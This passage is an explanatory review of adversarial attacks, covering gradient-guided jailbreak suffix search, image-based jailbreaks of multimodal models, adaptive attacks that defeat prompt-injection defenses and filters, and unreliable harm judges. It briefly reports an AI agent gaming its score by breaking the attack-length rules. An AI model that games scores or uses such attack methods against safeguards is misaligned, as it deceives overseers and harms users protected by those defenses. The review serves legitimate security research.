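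They also attacked GPT-2, an early language model that continues whatever text it receives. A nonsensical phrase of six text fragments made 63% of its outputs explicitly racist, and 58% of the outputs from a version about three times as large. However, GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the attack had no safeguard to overcome.

### Making a compliant answer more probable

An attacker who wants an image classifier to give a wrong label knows which score to change, but a chatbot could phrase a forbidden answer in countless ways, so it is less clear what the search should aim for. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted only the first few words of the answer, in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the ones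 before it, so an answer that opens by agreeing usually goes on to fulfill the request.

Let $x$ be the request together with the attacker's added text, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ the tokens of the compliant opening. The search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\big(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big),$$

which is the same as making the whole opening as probable as possible. Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.6 and 0.9, each time assuming that the earlier ones are already in place. The probability of the whole opening is their product, 0.0054, and the loss is 5.2. If some added text raises the first probability to 0.5 and leaves the others alone, the opening's probability becomes 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.3. Nearly all the resistance was in the first token, and once the model has produced it, the rest follows easily.

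The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of swapping one token for another. Trying every combination isn't possible either, because 20 added tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can form more than $10^{89}$ texts. Zou and colleagues used the gradient only to suggest promising swaps, and then measured how well a sample of them worked.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" searched for one text that would jailbreak a model on 25 different requests, then tested it on 100 new ones. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the text succeeded on 98%. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse, it succeeded on 84%, compared with 35% for the best earlier automated method.

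The texts were mostly gibberish, but some contained rough requests for the opening words the search targeted, even though the search did not reward readable text. Adversarial changes to images, by contrast, rarely mean anything to a person.

### What happened to transfer

Zou and colleagues then sent texts optimized on open models to commercial chatbots, whose parameters they couldn't see. The table gives the share of 388 forbidden requests that succeeded.

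| Target | Request alone | With one added text | At least one of four added texts worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

(For PaLM-2, a request counted as successful if any of eight answers complied.)

Jailbreaks seemed to transfer at least as readily as adversarial images in these results, but Zou and colleagues urged caution because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. An attack on Vicuna was therefore partly an attack on an imitation of GPT-3.5. An attacker who trains a substitute image classifier on labels produced by the target has the same advantage. Claude 2, which Vicuna did not imitate, resisted the attacks almost completely, though an input filter may have helped.

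Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack with thirteen open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Texts optimized on Vicuna and similar models had no effect on three models trained on ratings of their answers as well as on examples. Attacking such models directly was also hard. Texts optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 points on average, and texts did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of the same model.

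This fits poorly with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for the smaller Llama model. Part of the gap may come from scoring. Zou and colleagues relied partly on matching phrases in the answers, while Meade and colleagues used a separate classifier to decide whether an answer was harmful. Meade and colleagues also chose a more varied set of requests, and they report that the search varies a lot from run to run.

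More recently, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a similar pattern in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which applied the same kind of gradient-guided search to prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They took texts that had worked on a small open Qwen model and tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

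This kind of added text transferred between families of models in 2023, but it now largely doesn't. Jailbreaks still resemble adversarial images in this respect, since altered photographs also transferred well among similar networks and badly between networks with different training. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, links successful transfer to how far the added text pushes a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with refusal.

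Success rates also vary widely for direct attacks with full access. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the method of Zou and colleagues succeeds 77% of the time on a Mistral model and 5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, though the 5% is a lower bound.

### Pictures that defeat refusal training

The two kinds of attack are most closely linked in models that accept both pictures and text. A month before Zou's paper, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared attacks through images and through text on such models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, trying to make them produce toxic phrases in the middle of harmless conversations.

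The first experiments used text, and the attacker could choose 30 tokens in the user's part of the conversation. The best existing method succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, which had some training to avoid harmful output. Either the training had made Vicuna robust or the attack was too weak to find adversarial inputs that existed.

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack methods on cases that were known to have a solution. They tried up to a million short texts on GPT-2, recorded unusual outputs that some of them produced, and then used the attack methods to search for any text that would produce those outputs. The best method solved 11% of the cases, and still only 31% with ten times as many tokens to work with. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

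They then attacked the models through the picture. In the models they tested, an image network turns the picture into lists of numbers like those that represent tokens inside the language model. The words in a vocabulary correspond to a limited set of these lists, but a picture can produce values in between. The attacker can therefore compute gradients from the model's answer back to the pixels and use projected gradient descent to change them.

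Attacks using an altered picture worked 100% of the time on all four model versions, including two built on Vicuna. Refusal training had blocked nearly every text attack but had no measurable effect on these.

The comparison favours images in that they started as random noise and had no tight limit on how far they could change. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the toxic words, even when Vicuna swore and then said it was joking. The models were also small and open. Even together, these caveats don't account for the difference between 8% and 100%.

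Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed where existing ones had failed. Within weeks, the new search proved them right by making Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 forbidden requests, using a separately optimized text for each. The two studies had different goals, so 8% and 99% don't measure exactly the same thing, but Vicuna's apparent resistance had clearly depended on which search was used.

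### The two problems side by side

| | Adversarial image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A wrong label for a picture that people would still label correctly | A harmful answer that the developer meant the model to refuse |
| Limits on the attacker | Usually a maximum distance from an original picture | Usually none on the text; sometimes the attacker may even retrain the model |
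| Search | Continuous: all pixels can move slightly at once | Discrete: the attacker swaps tokens or rewrites whole passages |
| Who finds the strongest attacks | Automated search that follows the gradient | Often human experts, according to Rando and colleagues |
| How testers judge harm | They compare the label with the correct one | People or another language model read the answer and decide |

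An altered picture that jailbreaks a chatbot is both an adversarial image and a jailbreak. The attacker searches for it as for other adversarial images, and succeeds when the chatbot complies with a request it was trained to refuse. This suggests that a model can have a weakness even if it is hard to find by searching through text.

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in the last row. An attacker may want an AI agent to send a particular email, and a tester can check whether the agent sent it.

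### Is the language-model problem harder?

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had led much of the re-testing of image defenses.

Nobody has formally defined "harmful" output. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but neither the user nor the tester learns anything. It is also unclear which attacks to allow. Anyone with a copy of an image classifier can retrain it to give wrong labels, but that attack would be pointless. Retraining a language model until it stops refusing is a serious attack, because the attacker wants the forbidden information and doesn't care whether the model still works well otherwise.

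Zou and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view of the same facts, considering jailbreaks more clear-cut than attacks on text classifiers. An attack on a text classifier must not change what the text means, and it is often debatable whether it does. No wording of a request should get a model to give seriously harmful help, so any input that does is a fair attack. Both views seem correct. It is easier to decide whether a jailbreak input is allowed, but without limits on the inputs, two teams can't easily tell whose defense withstood the harder test.

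The lack of a limit matters more for defenses. Certified defenses need a stated distance, and jailbreaks have none. Adversarial training needs a fast search for strong attacks, but Rando and colleagues note that developers mostly train language models on attacks they already know. Training on known attacks can go wrong, as it did when the reading program learned to ignore the last sentence.

To evaluate jailbreaks and defenses, testers commonly ask another language model whether an answer is harmful. This judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defense that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers the judge misses. Testers must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing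 everything. Companies also update commercial models without announcing it, so when an attack stops working, the company may have improved the model's defenses or only blocked that one attack.

Hofer and colleagues measured how unreliable a judge can be. Their judge, a smaller version of GPT-5, predicted from an agent's first reply whether a prompt injection would succeed, and a program then checked what the agent had done. For the small Qwen model, only 52% of the attacks that the judge counted as successes had worked. For GPT-5, it was 29%. The judge missed no real successes, so all its errors made the attacks look more successful than they were.

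Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view, one of which is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real ones. Language-model researchers could have studied a limited problem, such as jailbreaks that change only a bounded part of a sentence, but mostly chose not to. This objection is strong. Letting chatbot users type anything answers Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about unrealistic attackers, but it leaves researchers without a common standard for comparing results.

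Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. But a user can split a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless, and the same knowledge can take many forms. Some researchers hope to detect harmful behavior from patterns inside the model instead. Rando and colleagues are doubtful, because similar detectors for altered images looked promising until someone attacked them directly.

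Others think several imperfect layers of protection may together reduce failures enough. The paper accepts that this approach has protected users, but warns that complicated, secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test. The last objection is that newer models are already harder to break. Its strength depends on the latest test results and on whether making attacks harder counts as progress. Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real security problem or advance scientific understanding, and they recommend narrow, formal problems for the second purpose.

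### Do people still find the best attacks?

If the table's claim that human experts find the strongest jailbreaks is true, developers can't automatically measure a model's worst case or generate the strongest attacks for training. Rando and colleagues base the claim on 2024 work by Li and colleagues. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had expected automated attacks to be faster and more effective than manual ones. (Carlini is an author of both the Rando and Zou papers.) But in the Zou paper's own experiment, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

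Experts have outperformed weak forms of automation at jailbreaking language models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares combinations of known techniques that experts assembled with combinations that a program picked at random from the same pool. The experts did better on every model. But on the two most vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini, the two approaches tended to succeed and fail on the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten pairs of model and subject. The experts seem to have made better use of weak points that random search also found. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because it doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones.

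The gradient made automated attacks on images strong, but it helps little with attacks on text. In part of their test, Hofer and colleagues replaced the changes chosen using the gradient with random ones and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%.

A search in which a language model writes and revises the attack succeeded 45.2% of the time over the full set of tasks on the small Qwen model, compared with 24.1% for gradient search. It also didn't need access to the target's parameters. Against GPT-5 it succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, but at least one attempt worked on 30% of the tasks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents improved the search methods themselves by devising attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

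The claim therefore looks right for random search and the gradient methods of 2023, but unsettled for searches that use a capable language model. Settling it would require giving skilled people and the best automated search the same target and budget. Comparisons made with 2024 models may also no longer hold, because success can depend heavily on which model writes the attack. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write a single injection for many tasks, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on the Qwen model, compared with 45.2% when GPT-5 was the writer.

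## Have defenses for language models failed in the same way?

Defenses for language models have mostly failed in the same way. Since 2023, researchers have published many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, often reporting attack success rates near zero. In the main re-tests, adaptive attacks broke nearly all of them. But rigorous testing is harder for text than it was for images, because no automated search for text attacks is as dependable as projected gradient descent was for images, and it is often unclear whether an attack has worked.

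### How the defenses work

The easiest defense is to add instructions. A developer can tell the model to ignore commands in the web pages and emails it reads, put markers around that material, or repeat the user's request after it. Spotlighting uses markers to distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. RPO searches for the added wording that best blocks a collection of known attacks.

Other defenses change the model's parameters through refusal training or adversarial training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign, for instance, use examples of attacks to train a model to follow the user and ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. This adds little computation to each answer, but Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that developers have to train every model separately.

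Circuit Breakers also uses training, but it targets the model's internal activity, disrupting the patterns that lead to a harmful answer so that the model produces gibberish instead. The hope is that requests with very different wording lead to similar patterns, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every wording.

Some defenses apply randomized smoothing to text by randomly altering copies of the input. As *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes it, the system checks whether the model complied or refused on each copy, then returns one of the answers from the majority. *SmoothLLM* (2023) alters the copies by changing random characters. Changing 10% of the characters in the gibberish texts that Zou and colleagues' search produces could cut their success rate to below 1%. But a request in ordinary English means much the same after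 a few typing errors, so there is less reason to expect this defense to stop a jailbreak that a person has written.

Filters screen a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Most are classifiers trained on known attacks. A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches gibberish. A few filters rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for it probably came from the material the agent was reading rather than the user.

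### Eight defenses against prompt injection

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small open models. The defenses included added instructions, adversarial training, paraphrasing of the untrusted text, and three filters. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense.

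To beat a filter, the attacker's text has to do two things at once, so the search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}.$$

The first loss is small when the agent begins the action the attacker wants, and the second is small when the filter rates the text as harmless. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5. A candidate text with losses of 0.2 and 3.0 has a weighted total of 1.6, while one with losses of 0.6 and 0.4 has a total of 0.5. The search selects the second text, which is slightly worse at steering the agent but much better at getting past the filter. Carlini and Wagner had beaten image detectors in much the same way.

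One filter, a classifier trained to recognize injections, flagged 61% of the original attacks. After the attacker adapted, it flagged 1% of attacks on one agent and 10% on the other. Paraphrasing failed as a defense too, because the attacker could search for text that still worked after rewording.

Attacks ended up succeeding more than 50% of the time against every defense. Only 9% of the original attacks had succeeded against the more resistant agent with no defense, so almost any defense would have looked good in a test on those attacks. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary use, and models of this size are much weaker than commercial ones.

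### Twelve defenses attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran a broader test of twelve defenses, using stronger attacks and larger models. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of these defenses.

The automated attacks all use the same loop, in which a program proposes texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and builds on the most promising texts. A language model wrote the texts in most of the tests, and in some it also received a description of the defense.

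| Family | Defense | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting; repeating the user's request | above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Adversarial training | StruQ | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Internal representations | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90–94% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
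| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |

(The rows use different tasks and models, so they don't rank the defenses.)

Meta SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard set of injection attacks. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also published results for prompt-injection defenses on several underlying models. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, and allowed the search up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fixed attack is a ready-made text included with AgentDojo.

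| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
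| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

(The attack figures for Protect AI leave out some scenarios that the filter makes impossible.)

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Anyone who used that attack to test a defense on the model would have measured a perfect score and could have wrongly credited the defense.

PIGuard was the hardest to beat with Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks, and nobody knows how well PIGuard would resist attacks after its developers tuned it to be usable.

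The last column is the best evidence for the defenses. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard seem to have cut the attack's success by more than a third. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would close the gap. That is plausible given how much the results vary between runs, but they did not show it.

They also left out a group of defenses that their attack could hardly have beaten. In designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden in that material can't add new actions. This works only for tasks the agent can plan in advance, which excludes requests like "do whatever this email asks", where the right action depends on the email.

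### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know which defense they faced, or whether there was one, but they could watch what the agent did. They beat every challenge, and their entries included 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search had tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while a single run of the search succeeded on 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. So the search was already about as good as a dedicated contestant, though not as good as several hundred people combined.

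A defense can fail in every challenge and still make successful attacks much rarer. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. But MELON made no clear difference on GPT-5, and the success rate on one Gemini model rose from 29% to 44% with Spotlighting. These rates are noisy because contestants kept resubmitting successful attacks to try to win a prize for the shortest one.

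### One attempt or fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain from repeated attempts. They used three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker might try to get a password out of the defender, or use a forged review to persuade it to accept a paper. Only the attacker retained memory of earlier rounds.

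| Defender | Attack success in round 1 | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Some of this increase could have come from more attempts alone. To check, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts in three of the scenarios, with or without access to their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see this history and none when they couldn't. Learning from the defender's answers therefore mattered much more than the number of attempts. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the figures in the table would probably be higher with more rounds.

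Defenders benefit from memory too. In another comparison, the attacker won 57% of contests against a defender that started over each round and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. A real attacker can often get around the defender's memory by opening a new session.

They also tried a very simple defense, a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. Attack success in six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on invented authority, successes fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In the password scenario the paragraph made no difference, with 18 successes in 45 contests both before and after. Added instructions can evidently fix a particular misunderstanding, even when the attacker adjusts, but they don't make the model robust in general.

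### Old causes and new ones

Nasr and colleagues blame much the same mistakes that researchers had found in the testing of image defenses. Designers used a fixed set of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose search with little computation and without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language-model defenses worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier. Jain and colleagues' results show why old attacks make a poor test. When they reran successful attacks, 67% worked again on the same model, but only 12% worked on a different one.

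The failures of adversarial training in language models also resemble earlier failures in image networks trained against weak attacks. The training defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke used attacks that were too weak or too narrow, so the models learned to resist little beyond those attacks.

In 2018, a careful designer of an image defense could learn a good deal by running projected gradient descent overnight. The equivalent for text is slow and unreliable. At its standard settings, Zou and colleagues' search needs 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token text. Designers of language-model defenses therefore have more excuse for weak tests than image researchers did, and they learn less from a failed search.

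The other new problem is that the language models used to judge whether a jailbreak has worked are unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against people. Of 6,642 answers that one automated judge had rated as harmful, people considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges were right only a little more than half the time. Agreement between judges didn't help much, because they were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong.

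The study looked only at answers that one judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so "coin flip" somewhat overstates the problem. But the flagged answers determine the reported success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and an attack makes 200 attempts at each request, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 98%, even if the model never gives harmful help. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that relies on very many attempts appeared to be the strongest before correction for such errors and the weakest afterward.

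Errors of this kind make defenses look worse than they are, while weak attacks have the opposite effect. Judges can also err in a defense's favor. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers can manipulate judges' verdicts, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on which model it uses and how its instructions are worded. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by checking their successful attacks by hand. For prompt injection, testers can usually check whether the agent took the forbidden action, so bad judging can't explain most of the failures.

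### AI agents as testers

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive testing, because every defense needed its own attack. Researchers have since tried to automate it with AI agents.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 75 image defenses and asked them to write attacks. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defense's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The highest success rate by any agent was 75% on the 24 defenses from a teaching course, which had clean and simple code, but only 21% on the 51 from real research projects.

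Most of the failures had little to do with the strength of the defense. The best agent on the real projects got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses that used an outdated version of a software library. When a defense hid its gradient, the agents often failed to notice. The agents used models from early 2025, so the 21% success rate is weak evidence of what agents can do now. The test cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so attacking all 75 would cost about $280 at the highest price.

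A year later, the agents in *Claudini* were inventing general attack methods instead of attacking one defense at a time. They developed some of these methods by trying to make small models produce random strings of tokens. The best of these then succeeded in 100% of cases against Meta SecAlign, a different and much larger model trained to resist prompt injections. The best earlier method had reached 82% after extensive tuning. Other methods, which the agents developed directly on an open safety classifier from OpenAI, succeeded against it up to 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

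The agents mostly combined and tuned published methods. That is still useful, since Tramèr and colleagues didn't need new techniques to break image defenses either. *Claudini* argues that every new defense should survive this kind of automated attack before anyone takes claims about it seriously.

Agents make honest testing easier, but people still have to check the results. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began gaming the score, for instance by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. Its score improved, but the attack worked no better on new requests. Easier testing also helps attackers, though perhaps less than it helps developers. The methods in *Claudini* need access to a model's parameters, and only the developer has that access when the model is closed.

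Designers of language-model defenses now often include adaptive tests in their papers, as designers of image defenses did by 2020. *APEX* (2026), a defense for AI agents published in October, reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two sets of tasks. On a third, an automated attack did barely better than the original attacks. The designers left it out of their adaptive results, explaining that it was too weak to be informative, and called for stronger attacks. The defense is therefore untested against a strong adaptive attack on that third set, because a weak attack's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

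### Do these results apply to commercial systems?

A company could reply that it uses several defenses at once. It may combine refusal training with input and output filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and it can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense separately, under conditions that favored the attacker. Their search could make 800 attempts per scenario without risking a ban, and when it attacked a filter, it could see the filter's confidence score. A company can withhold that score and limit attempts.

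This is a good reason not to read the 90% figures as estimates for commercial products, but it doesn't show that layers solve the problem. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, one attempt in a thousand would get through, and an attacker with 800 attempts would still have a 55% chance of at least one success. Layers are also rarely independent. A request that gets past one filter is likely to get past the next, particularly if developers trained both on the same known attacks. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several filters at once, though they give no success rates for the combinations. One of the defenses they broke, Model Armor, is a commercial product that Google sells to other companies.

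## What could explain a weakness that survives changes of architecture?

An explanation that covers spam filters, image networks and chatbots can't depend on a single design. The simplest candidate is the training goal of low average loss on ordinary examples, which has hardly changed since 2004.

### Training for the average case

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks are at least capable of resisting attack. With enough units, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function, including one that gives the same label to every image close to a training image. A linear model can't do this, because its score can't stay constant around one example and still change on the way to the next. But ordinary training doesn't favor a robust function over a fragile one that labels the training images equally well.

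Their experiments with digits support this. Training their deep maxout network on randomly changed digits lowered its error rate under the one-step gradient attack only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on changes that followed the gradient lowered it to 17.9%. Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so a network that trains on them is still solving an average-case problem. The 17.9% figure overstates the network's robustness, because the network was tested against the same attack it had trained on, but Mądry and colleagues later got large gains against stronger attacks too.

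On this account, a new architecture will have the same weakness for as long as developers train it only for average success. However, this doesn't explain why the failures lie so close to ordinary inputs, or why one image fools several networks. Average-case training permits adversarial examples but doesn't guarantee them, so something else has to produce them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier on pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. The classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn a black right half past grey toward white, and by then a person would change their answer too.

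### Is it because networks are too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness arises because many tiny input changes add up in a linear score, as in the earlier example with 150,528 inputs. They expected the same effect in deep networks, which designers keep nearly linear.

Linear behavior could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for one task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, whose weights come out much the same whichever examples it learns from. Consistent with this, a deep network and a linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 84.6% of the examples they both misclassified. A radial basis function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network on 54.3% of their shared errors, still far above the 11% expected from picking one of the nine wrong digits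 at random. It also agreed with the linear classifier 53.6% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that it behaves partly like a linear model.

The account predicts that any architecture that is easy to train because it is nearly linear will be easy to attack. Tanay and Griffin objected, among other things, that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger image needn't be easier to attack. They enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave the attacker over 50 times as many pixels to change. At both sizes, linear classifiers misread 2.7% of ordinary digits, and the attack had to change a typical pixel by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 to make them misread 99%. Adding pixels is therefore not enough on its own to make a classifier easier to attack, though more detailed pictures might behave differently, because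 enlarging a picture mostly repeats what is already in it.

They also doubted that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. The change that fools a linear classifier on digits is easy to see and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fools a deep network on photographs is invisible and looks like noise.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined at corners, and the paper gives a method for finding every corner on a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its altered copy crossed many pieces, whereas the strictest version of Goodfellow and colleagues' account places both images on the same piece. In one set of tests, the median line toward an adversarial example crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as a line of the same length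 in a random direction. The gradient along the line toward the adversarial example differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer pieces, so the robust networks were more linear.

These results rule out the strict version of the linearity hypothesis. A looser version is still plausible, because a single step along the gradient fools most ordinary networks. But linearity alone can't explain the vulnerability, since a linear function with a small enough slope is robust.

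Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial vulnerability comes from the tilt of the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers as input. The first is about 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while the second is always within 0.002 of zero and is unrelated to the animal. One classifier uses the first number as its score. Another adds 100 times the second number to that score, which changes it by at most 0.2 on ordinary inputs, so the two classifiers agree on them. To make the first classifier label a cat as a dog, an attacker has to lower the first number by more than 1. With the second classifier, the attacker only has to lower the second number by just over 0.01.

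In their linear experiments, this tilt appeared when the classifier overfitted its training data, and a suitable penalty on the weights prevented the strongest adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that common remedies for overfitting did little to reduce the vulnerability of deep networks. So tilting shows how a boundary can lie so close to the data, but overfitting is probably not the main reason this happens in deep networks.

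### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In the tilting example, the second number was useless. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers often exploit patterns that do help predict the label, though people can't see them.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if

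$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,$$

and robust if it stays useful after the attacker has made the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

For example, suppose ear shape gives +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of photographs, so its average in the first formula is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint texture in the fur matches in 95%, which gives 0.9. A permitted change can move the ear feature by 0.1 and the texture feature by 2.5. Under attack, the averages become 0.7 for the ears and −1.6 for the texture, so the texture now indicates the wrong animal on average. Ordinary training depends only on the 0.8 and the 0.9, so it favors the texture.

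To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

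| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Random guessing would get 10% right. The last row is the most surprising, because the visible content there is misleading. If every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, a network that learns what dogs look like will call ordinary dogs cats. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the faint changes, and those changes must resemble something in ordinary photographs of cats.

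Two networks that learn from similar data will probably pick up many of the same brittle patterns. A change that adds a faint cat pattern to a photograph of a dog will then fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on photographs altered using a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these photographs, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

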